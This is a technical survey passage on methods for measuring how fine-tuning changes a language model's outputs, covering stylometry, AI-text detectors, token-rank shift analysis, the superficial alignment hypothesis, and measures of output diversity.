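### Measuring changes in chat behaviour

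Scores on Pile passages can miss the changes that matter most in a chat model. If fine-tuning taught a model to refuse certain requests inside a chat template but didn't change its predictions on plain documents, its distance from the base model on the Pile would be zero, even with a larger sample. Kishino and colleagues found that a fresh set of 10,000 passages gave nearly the same distances between checkpoints of one model (a correlation of 0.99), but they didn't test other kinds of text.

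*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) adapts the method to chat by scoring responses to prompts, using each model's own chat template. Its main text set has 10,000 prompts and responses from Tülu 3's SFT data. After fine-tuning on Tülu 3's data, a version of Qwen2.5-7B gave these responses log probabilities 43 nats higher on average. On responses from another instruction collection, the average fell by 10 nats. The variance formula subtracts the average from d, which removes this kind of shift, so the average should be reported separately.

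They also checked the formula against Monte Carlo estimates from sampled responses. For every pair among eight tuned models, they averaged the KLs in the two directions, and the rank correlation with the formula was 0.94. With a more varied set of 24 models it fell to 0.83, and to 0.71 when they kept the two directions separate. The correlation was higher for pairs from the same family (0.91) than for pairs from different families (0.78), as expected, since the formula assumes small differences. This is encouraging for comparing a base model with its fine-tunes, although all 24 models were already tuned. Rank correlations only test whether the formula puts pairs in the right order. The Monte Carlo values are also approximate, because the responses were sampled with top-p at 0.95 and from only the 50 most likely tokens.

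For this check, the fixed texts were responses from all the models being compared, rather than texts from a training set. The same approach would suit a series of fine-tuning checkpoints. Each checkpoint would generate one response per prompt, and every checkpoint would then score all the responses. For a single base model and its tuned version, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator is better because it needs only one set of samples per direction and doesn't assume that the models are close.

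## Measuring change in writing style

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features, so it can show whether a fine-tuned model now writes longer words, more lists or fewer past-tense verbs. A KL divergence of 7 nats or a classifier accuracy of 97% shows that fine-tuning changed the model's outputs, but not which of these features changed. Stylometry misses any change outside its list of features, so it usually detects less than a good classifier would, but each of its numbers is easy to interpret.

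### From counts to a distance

A stylometric comparison has four steps:

1. Choose features that a program can count, before looking at the results.
2. Count them in every text and convert the counts to rates per 1,000 words.
3. Standardise each rate by subtracting the average for human texts and dividing by the standard deviation between human texts.
4. Combine the differences between the two models into one distance, for example by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.

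Here is an invented example with three features. Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". A present participial clause is a phrase like "smiling at the crowd" in "She left, smiling at the crowd".

| Feature, per 1,000 words | Human average | Human standard deviation | Base | Tuned | Tuned − base, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 40 | 25 | 38 | 30 | −0.32 |
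| Nominalisations | 20 | 10 | 21 | 35 | +1.40 |
| Present participial clauses | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | +1.80 |

The distance between the two models is √(0.32² + 1.40² + 1.80²), or 2.30. Human writers differ so much in their use of the past tense that a fall of 8 past-tense verbs is unremarkable. Without step 3, however, that fall would outweigh the rise of 1.8 in participial clauses so heavily that the rise would hardly affect the distance.

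The base model is 0.24 from the human average and the tuned model is 2.53 from it. Many studies report only these two distances, which give only a range for the distance between the models, from their difference (2.29) to their sum (2.77). If both models were 2 standard deviations from the human average, they could be identical or 4 standard deviations apart.

This simple distance compares only averages, so it would miss a tuned model that used the human average of 20 nominalisations in every text. It also counts a change twice if two features nearly always occur together.

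Measuring rare features takes a lot of text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics from Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model used none in 9,241. If both models used them at the same rate, all four would come from the same model about 13% of the time, and more often if one essay contained several. The base model also had 28 instances of Markdown formatting, while the tuned model had 5. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, and it runs against the common impression that tuning adds formatting.

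Testing many features risks false positives. With 67 features and a 5% threshold, about three will appear to differ by chance even if the models are identical, so the threshold has to be stricter the more features are tested.

### Biber's features and dimensions

Many studies use a list of 67 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, the passive voice, and "downtoners" such as "barely" and "slightly". A program labels every word with its part of speech and dictionary form, then applies rules to find each feature. The same program should process both models' texts, because different programs make different mistakes.

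Biber also found that certain features rise and fall together across kinds of writing, and grouped them into six dimensions. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) explain how to read these dimensions in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. Dimension 1 separates "involved" from "informational" writing. A text scores high on it if it has many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, short words, and verbs like "assume" and "believe", so a chatty letter would score high and an encyclopaedia entry low. Dimension 2 measures storytelling, and past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns raise the score. Dimension 3 separates writing that depends on the situation, with words like "here" and "yesterday", from writing that spells out what it refers to. A shift on one of these dimensions is easier to interpret than separate changes in the rates of a dozen features.

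In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of the 67 features instead of averages. They standardise the features within one kind of writing, such as news or conversation, and compute the squared MMD, the kernel distance described earlier, between 600 human texts and 600 generated ones. The same distance between two sets of human texts gives a noise floor, with an upper limit of about 0.0025. The distances for all seven tuned models were above that limit in all five kinds of writing, but the models' ranking changed from one kind to another. Qwen models were closest to human conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B was closest to academic introductions and how-to articles.

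In the same study, logistic regression on the 67 rates told human texts from generated ones with 88.1% accuracy over all five kinds together, and 92.0% to 98.8% within each kind. The rates become stable only in texts of about 400 words, so the 256-token samples in the plan above are too short. Samples for stylometry should run to about 600 tokens.

Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these models tend not to follow instructions. The same procedure works for a base model and its fine-tuned version if both continue openings written by people and a second sample from the base model provides the noise floor.

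### Which version writes more like people?

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the models' next 500 words with the human author's. As Abbas (2025) recounts in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, a classifier using 66 of Biber's features identified which of seven sources (a human or one of six models) wrote a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The base versions of Llama matched human writing better than the tuned versions.

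Johndrow reports in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, an article from the researchers' university, that the study's tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. GPT-4o, for example, wrote of a wrestler "leaning on his agility" and "evading Show's heavy blows" in a single sentence. It also used the passive without a named agent half as often as people do. The frequent participial clauses and nominalisations fit a dense style with many nouns, which the tuned models kept up even though they were prompted to match the style, tone and diction of the opening.

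Milička and colleagues' benchmark gave a similar result with different texts. They took 500 samples of British English from many genres, described in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025). They used the first 500 words of each sample as the prompt and the remaining text, about 1,500 words, as the human reference. For each of Biber's six dimensions, they averaged the difference between the model's continuation and the human one, then divided this average by a standard error from the human texts, which reflects how much the second part of a text normally differs from the first. The model's overall score is the length of the vector formed by these six numbers, computed as in the example above.

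The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best score in English, with an average shift comparable to the natural difference between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on Dimension 3, where most of the other models shifted strongly towards more explicit language. It still differed significantly from the human texts on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4.

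The scores make shifts in style look large because they are measured in standard errors of the average, which shrink as texts are added. With 500 texts, the standard error is about 22 times smaller than the standard deviation for one text, so a score of 10 is a shift of only about 0.45 standard deviations. The same shift would score 20 with 2,000 texts, so scores are comparable only between collections of the same size.

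An average can also hide a few extreme failures. Milička and colleagues plotted individual texts and found that the tuned Llama had failed completely on some of them, which clustered near −30 on Dimension 1. Part of its average shift therefore comes from these bad continuations rather than from a general change of style. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they compared the chat version with a version that continues text without a chat prompt, though that version had also been tuned. The shifts on the first two dimensions were mainly in fiction, while journalism and academic writing hardly changed.

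The prompt format is a confounder here too. The tuned models received an instruction to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words, because without one they tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it. The base models received only the text. Milička and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's style with ChatGPT's long system prompt was closer to that of several GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short instruction. Temperature had no systematic effect.

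Reinhart's and Milička's results agree in direction, and together they make it likely that tuning moved Llama's prose away from ordinary human writing. Neither comparison gave the base and tuned versions identical input, so it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the weights and how much from the prompt. Comparing unrelated models gives even weaker evidence about the effect of tuning. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary in news text from tuned models than from base models, but the tuned models were also newer and had different pretraining data.

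Results from learned measures of style also depend on genre. Abbas tested embeddings trained to represent style separately from topic, using them to pick which of two continuations, one human and one generated, was closer to the human opening. When the generated continuation came from a tuned Llama, this method picked the human text every time for podcast transcripts but only 55% of the time for academic articles. With 100 texts per genre, 55% can't be distinguished from guessing.

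### What AI-text detectors can measure

Commercial detectors can measure style without a feature list or training. Anand and colleagues used them to score continuations of 500 human openings from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They matched the lengths, as described earlier, and removed the shared opening before scoring.

| Detector | Base texts flagged as AI | Tuned texts flagged as AI |
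|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

All the other detectors except Fast-DetectGPT also flagged the tuned models more often. Fast-DetectGPT had a high rate of false alarms on human text.

Pangram flagged the tuned texts 89.3 percentage points more often than the base texts. The rate of a yes-or-no verdict can differ between two models by at most their TV, so the average TV between the sampled base and tuned texts is at least 0.89, before allowing for sampling error. A judge who answered "tuned" whenever Pangram flagged a text would be right 94.7% of the time, although nobody trained Pangram for this comparison.

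The samples differ somewhat from what the models would normally produce. Anand and colleagues removed degenerate base-model texts, using another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to help choose which to keep. They consider this conservative because it compares the tuned models with the base models' better writing. The base and tuned models also received different prompt formats, but as reported earlier, that explains only part of the gap.

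A detector only measures movement from human writing towards the assistant writing it learned to recognise. Pangram flagged fewer than one in ten of the base models' texts, although all of them were machine-made, so it largely detects assistant style rather than machine authorship. This makes it useful for checking whether fine-tuning gave a model that style. But a low detection rate doesn't show that a model changed little. If fine-tuning taught a base model to write like a Victorian novelist, its outputs could change completely while the rate stayed near zero.

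Detectors are also poor at ranking tuned models. Pangram flagged between 95.6% and 100% of the texts from each of 11 tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These rates are too close to 100% to show which model changed most. A company can also update its detector at any time, so the two sets of texts should go through the same version.

Anand and colleagues checked the shift with a second measure, which doesn't depend on any detector's training. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text from before 2023, and averaged the lengths of these runs. If "the film was good" appears in the collection, the runs have lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.5. If only "the film" and "was good" appear, the lengths are 2, 1, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.5. In all five domains, human continuations scored highest,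 followed by base models and then tuned models, though the differences were small for opinion pieces. Tuned models thus reuse fewer of the word sequences people write. This is consistent with a distinct assistant style, but a writer with unusually original phrasing would also score low.

### A study that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that tuning is not the cause of the "AI voice". The study generated 1,000 outputs from each model and counted 24 features, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". It then divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large general corpus. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as the corpus does. Averaging the 24 ratios gives each model's score:

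| Model | Base average | Tuned average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, which Mahapatra takes as evidence that the style arises before tuning. But OLMo's average rose by 1,194%, and the test should be examined more closely because it did not find a rise that large significant.

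Most of the rise comes from Markdown headers, which the tuned OLMo used at 2,097 times the corpus rate. They contribute 87 of the 104.6. The phrase "in conclusion", at 248 times the corpus rate, contributes another 10. The remaining 22 features average about 7.5 times the corpus rate.

The figure of 2,097 is fragile because headers hardly ever occur in Dolma, OLMo's baseline corpus. At the reported rate, a sample of 30 million tokens would contain about 13. The rate is 800 times higher in the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models, and the same outputs would have scored 2.6 against that baseline. The tuned OLMo wrote about nine headers per 10,000 tokens, which is only 1.3 standard deviations above the Dolma average when standardised as in the first example.

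Mahapatra doesn't name the test behind the p-values. An ordinary t-test across the 24 features would divide the average rise by its standard error, which depends on how much the rise varies between features. Suppose one feature's ratio rises by M and the other 23 stay the same. The average rise and its standard error are then both M/24, so the test statistic is 1 and the p-value is 0.33, however large M is. OLMo is close to this case, so even a hundred times as many headers would not have made its result significant. A t-test would give it a p-value of roughly 0.27, near the reported 0.26.

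Such a test treats the 24 features as the sample and measures whether features in general become more common. But whether two models write differently depends on their outputs, and there are 1,000 of those per model. No feature in the base OLMo's outputs exceeded 99 times its corpus rate. In 1,000 outputs of 300 tokens each, the base model would therefore write at most 12 headers and the tuned model about 260, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

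In the one pair whose average fell, the fall also depends on a single rare feature. The base Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the corpus rate, or about once in 9,400 tokens, while the tuned version used no feature at more than 87 times the corpus rate. Without "delve into", the average rises from 5.2 for the base model to at least 7.3 for the tuned one. The Mistral comparison has a different flaw, in that it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned model.

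Even a well-chosen test cannot show that two models are alike just by finding no difference. A large p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. For OLMo, the t-test's 95% confidence interval for the change in the average ratio would run from about −84 to +277. To show that two models are alike, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible and then showing that the whole interval lies within that margin.

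Mahapatra's figures do support the narrower point that some of what people call AI style is the style of the genre users request. The base models also used many of these features far more often than the general corpus, probably because all 15 prompts asked for expository essays, which contain more phrases like "in conclusion" than the average web page. This is a good reason to compare models with human texts of the same kind, as Reinhart, Milička and Anand did.

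A better analysis of the same outputs would compare the tuned and base models directly by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their rates for each feature. Adding half a count to each total avoids dividing by zero. On this scale a doubling and a halving are equally large. OLMo's use of headers would rise by at least four doublings, which is large but can't dominate the other 23 features. Resampling whole prompts would give each feature a margin of error, but 15 prompts are too few to make that margin reliable.

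## Finding which tokens changed

Counts of style features show how a model's writing changed on average, but not where in a response the changes occur. A token-level comparison can show where by checking, for each token in the tuned model's response, whether the base model would have chosen the same one.

### Ranking each token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, proposed the procedure that most later studies follow:

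1. Give the tuned model a prompt and generate a response, always taking the most likely token.
2. At each position, give the base model the prompt and the response up to that point.
3. Find the base rank of the tuned model's next token, which is 1 plus the number of tokens that the base model considers more likely.
4. Call the position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

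In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the tuned model replies, "Sure! The capital is Paris."

| Tuned model's token | Base model's top choice | Base rank | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | What | 45 | Shifted |
| ! | , | 2 | Marginal |
| The | The | 1 | Unshifted |
| capital | capital | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | of | 2 | Marginal |
| Paris | Paris | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | Unshifted |

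Four of the seven positions are unshifted, including the one with the answer, and only the opening word is shifted.

The categories are coarse. When Lin and colleagues asked Llama 2's chat version who created Superman, it called the two creators "comic book artists". The base model ranked "artists" third, at 13%, behind "writers" at 58%, so the position counts as marginal. But the chat model was almost evenly split, with 48% on "artists" and 45% on "writers". If those two figures had been swapped, the position would have counted as unshifted, even though the probability of "artists" would still have more than tripled.

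### Mostly style, and mostly early

Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, 200 of which tested safety. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were among the base model's top three choices. The share of shifted tokens was similarly low in two other pairs, where fine-tuning used SFT alone.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a response, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that began a refusal, such as "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The models differed most at the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank fell below 5, and near the end the base model often gave the chat model's tokens a probability close to 1.

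However, the chat model received its official template and a long system prompt about being safe and honest, while the base model received only the question in a simple layout. Some of the shifts, especially in refusals, may therefore come from the system prompt.

Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 project that turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples.

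If so, the right prompt should make a base model a good assistant without further training. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for its chat version. Lin and colleagues add that maths and coding may still need training.

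### How much fits in the output layer

The hypothesis is hard to test as stated. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis has no definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its supporters and critics have often tested different claims.

One testable version comes from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained only its output layer to imitate the chat model's next-token probabilities. They count whatever this recovers as superficial, because the layers that combine information from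 different parts of the text stay as they were. For Llama 2, the results were:

| Test | Size | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
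| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer recovered the whole gain in safety, about 80% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in maths. It also brought the KL divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but not as close later in the response.

One maths problem shows what was missing. A shopper buys several dozen of each of three kinds of pastry. The base model only added up the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it worked out the cost of each kind correctly, as the chat model did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694, which differs from $894 in one digit that is unrelated to style.

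These results contradict the strong claim that tuning changes only style. They also show that "superficial" describes where in the network a change can be made, not how much the change matters. A model that stops answering harmful requests has changed a great deal in practice. The output layer is also not small, with about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B.

### Reasoning training

Training for reasoning fits the hypothesis less well than training for chat. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that when models were fine-tuned on tasks such as maths, their style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer and reinforcement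 learning then improved the reasoning.

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models' top choices of token differed at each position. For a chat model and a base model, disagreement fell as the response went on and stayed low. For a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter base or chat model, it fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. Size probably isn't the main reason for this disagreement, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less often.

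The later rise may be partly an artefact. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) warns that averages by absolute position can mislead when responses vary in length. Only long responses have a 2,000th token, for example, and these may come from harder problems. Dividing each position by the length of its response avoids this.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions, although most of the disagreements they found were at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Sorting tokens into style and content doesn't show which ones affect the answer, because a word that looks stylistic, such as "wait", can begin a check that catches an error.

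### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the same rank categories to compare SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the categories to continued pretraining, which teaches an existing model more about a subject.

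| Source | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chat tuning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SFT on reasoning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO on reasoning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| *ADEPT* | Continued pretraining, general knowledge | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| *ADEPT* | Continued pretraining, maths | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

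GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than SFT but improved the models at least as much in most comparisons. On a set of general reasoning tests, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 60.2 to 61.7 with SFT and to 63.8 with GRPO. The starting models had already been post-trained, so the shares of shifted tokens cover only the extra training. SFT also ran for about 1,500 steps, while GRPO ran for about 190 at a fifth of the learning rate, which could account for some of the difference between the two methods.

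Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the Qwen3-14B base model on the same maths problems, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. On average, a token's rank differed from its rank in the base model by 10.6 places after SFT and by 0.98 places after reinforcement learning. On the maths test MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for SFT and 0.084 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the test rose from 60.4% to 77.2% with SFT and to 87.8% with reinforcement learning.

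A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own sampled responses, so it mostly raises the probability of tokens that the model already ranked highly. SFT here trained the model to copy a larger model's solutions, which contain tokens it would rarely have generated.

The continued-pretraining rows weaken the case for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training on new subject matter shifted a share of tokens close to that for chat tuning. It should have shifted a much higher share if a low share meant that training had taught only style. Most tokens in any fluent text are easy to predict from the words before them, so a large majority will be unshifted after many kinds of training.

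### How a few tokens redirect a response

Rank analysis scores the base model only on text that the tuned model has already written. In the example about France, the base model ranks "Paris" first after "Sure! The capital is". On its own, it would have started with "What" and might have gone on to write another quiz question, but the analysis doesn't include that text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes how sampling "hotel" instead of "spaceship" can change the rest of a story. To see what the base model would have written, a researcher can also generate responses with it and rank their tokens under the tuned model.

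In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested how much the changed tokens matter. They took the Qwen2.5-32B base model and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, called SimpleRL and DAPO. One model wrote each response, except that where the two models' next-token probabilities clearly differed, the other model chose the token. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the results were:

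| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing at most a tenth of the tokens was enough to create or remove the whole gain in accuracy. Yet where the models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, so most of these decisive positions would count as unshifted or marginal under the rank categories.

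*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports a similar effect with tokens from a much smaller model. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the Gemma 2 27B base model solved 6.7% of the problems and a tuned 2-billion-parameter model solved 4.7%. When the small model supplied a word wherever the large one was uncertain, the pair solved 86%, while the tuned 27B model solved 82%. Across the paper's experiments, the small models supplied about 10% of the tokens.

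This supports the part of the hypothesis about where abilities come from, since neither model could do the puzzle alone and the small one contributed so little text. But tuning could still change the outputs a lot, because a small amount of information can change a great deal of text. For example, the instruction "answer in French" changes nearly every word of a reply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 151 kilobytes can be enough to adapt a pretrained model to do well on some tasks.

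Most single tokens matter much less. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) found the first point in a GSM8K solution where a tuned model and its base chose tokens that differed in content, inserted one model's token or the other's, and let the tuned model finish. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 74.9% accurate with its own token and 71.7% accurate with the base model's, so it could usually recover from one token it would not have chosen.

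Refusals are an exception. Suppose that, for a dangerous request, the tuned model begins with "Sorry" 99% of the time and the base model 1% of the time, and that their predictions are otherwise identical. A 100-token refusal then has one shifted token, but the TV between the models' responses is 0.98. If one prompt in 20 is like this and all responses are 100 tokens long, the change affects one token in 2,000. An average over all tokens would hide this change, so shifts should be reported separately for each kind of prompt.

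### Few shifted tokens, but easily distinguished texts

A small share of shifted tokens can make whole texts easy to tell apart, even when no single token is decisive, because the evidence accumulates. Suppose a 200-token reply has ten places where the tuned model uses a favourite word with probability 0.80 and the base model uses it with probability 0.05. Suppose also that these choices are independent and that the models agree on the other 190 tokens. At most 5% of the positions are shifted, but a judge who says "tuned" when at least four of the favourite words appear, and "base" otherwise, will be right 99.9% of the time.

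Texts can be just as easy to tell apart when no tokens are shifted. In the film example, "good" is the most likely word for both models, so the position is unshifted. But if a text contained 100 independent choices like this, a judge could tell which model wrote it more than 99.9% of the time by counting how often "good" appeared.

This applies only to sampled text. If both models always took the most likely token, they would write "good" every time and nobody could tell them apart. Rank categories describe the top choices but miss changes in the underlying probabilities, so a study of sampled outputs should also report the average KL or TV at each position.

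## Measuring lost diversity separately from distance

A large distance between a tuned model and its base doesn't show whether the outputs became less varied. Suppose a base model, asked to suggest a pet, answers "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. Three fine-tunes change its answers in different ways:

| Model | cat | dog | rabbit | hamster | TV from base | Best accuracy | Entropy (bits) |
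|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Narrowed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 0 |
| Widened | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 75% | 2 |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 1 |

All three models are equally far from the base model by TV, and an ideal judge would recognise their answers equally often. But the narrowed model lost one bit (0.69 nats) of entropy, the widened model gained one bit, and the shifted model's entropy didn't change. KL doesn't track these changes in diversity either. The tuned-to-base KL is 0.69 nats for the narrowed model and infinite for the other two, although only the widened model became more varied.

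A small distance limits how much diversity can have changed. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. One divided by this probability gives an effective number of choices. In the film example, the collision probability is 0.38 for the base model and 0.665 for the tuned one, so the effective number of choices falls from 2.6 to 1.5. They prove that two models' collision probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL between them. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the difference is at most 0.1, but diversity could have risen or fallen.

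### Five measures on the same responses

Diversity measures disagree mainly because some count different wording as variety and others count different meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call these form diversity and content diversity. Here are two invented sets of answers to "How was the film?":

- **Varied content:** "It was very good", "It was very bad", "It was very long", "It was very short".
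- **Varied wording:** "It was very good", "I really enjoyed it", "A truly excellent film", "Wonderful, I loved it".

| Measure | Varied content | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over exact texts (nats) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Entropy over meanings (nats) | 1.39 | 0 |
| Different words ÷ total words | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Vendi score | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Contradiction score | 4 | −12 |

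Entropy depends on which responses count as the same. Exact matching fails on long responses, as it does in kernel tests, so someone has to group the responses first, for example by the opinion they express. Computing entropy from the model's token probabilities avoids the grouping but counts every rephrasing as variety.

The distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) by the total number. With single words, the varied-content set has 7 different words out of 16, and the varied-wording set has 13. The score therefore ranks the varied-wording set as more diverse, which is the wrong order for anyone interested in content.

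Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. The table uses an assumed similarity of 0.5 for every pair in the varied-content set and 0.8 for every pair in the varied-wording set. Opposite opinions can have fairly similar embeddings because the texts share a topic and most of their words.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. For n responses, the calculation is:

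1. Fill an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, counting each response's similarity to itself as 1.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Compute the table's eigenvalues, a list of n numbers that standard software returns. Here they are never negative and always add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities, compute their entropy in nats, and raise e to that power.

If the responses fall into groups, with identical responses within each group and completely dissimilar responses across groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the responses. Ninety copies of one response and ten of another give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.38. The varied-content set gives one eigenvalue of 0.625 and three of 0.125, for a score of 2.9.

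The Vendi score's advantage over mean distance is that it doesn't level off as the number of groups grows. With two, four and eight equal groups of this kind, the chance that two random responses differ is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. A variant of the score replaces ordinary entropy with versions that give rare items more weight (low orders) or less weight (high orders). For the ninety-and-ten example, the score is 1.60 at order 0.5 and 1.11 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

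*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) computes the contradiction score with a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each ordered pair adds 1 for a contradiction and subtracts 1 for an implication. In the varied-content set, "good" contradicts "bad" and "long" contradicts "short", which adds 4 when counted in both directions. If the model judges that all the varied-wording answers imply each other, that set scores −12. Inference models are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared longer outputs sentence by sentence, matched by position. They also warn that a high score could come from a real range of views or from incoherence.

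### Agreement with human judgements

Tevet and Berant tested measures against sets whose diversity they controlled. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, as different in content as possible, and then rephrased one of them five times. A measure of content should score the different responses above the rephrasings. In a separate test, a model generated sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The table gives rank correlations across three tasks (ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word opening):

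| Measure | Correlation with content diversity | Correlation with temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Human ratings | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

Distinct-n follows temperature more closely than people's ratings do, which suggests that temperature mostly changes wording. On the reply task, the best version of the contradiction score reached 0.62 for content, compared with 0.59 for embeddings and 0.63 for people's ratings. With 200 sets, these scores are too close to tell apart.

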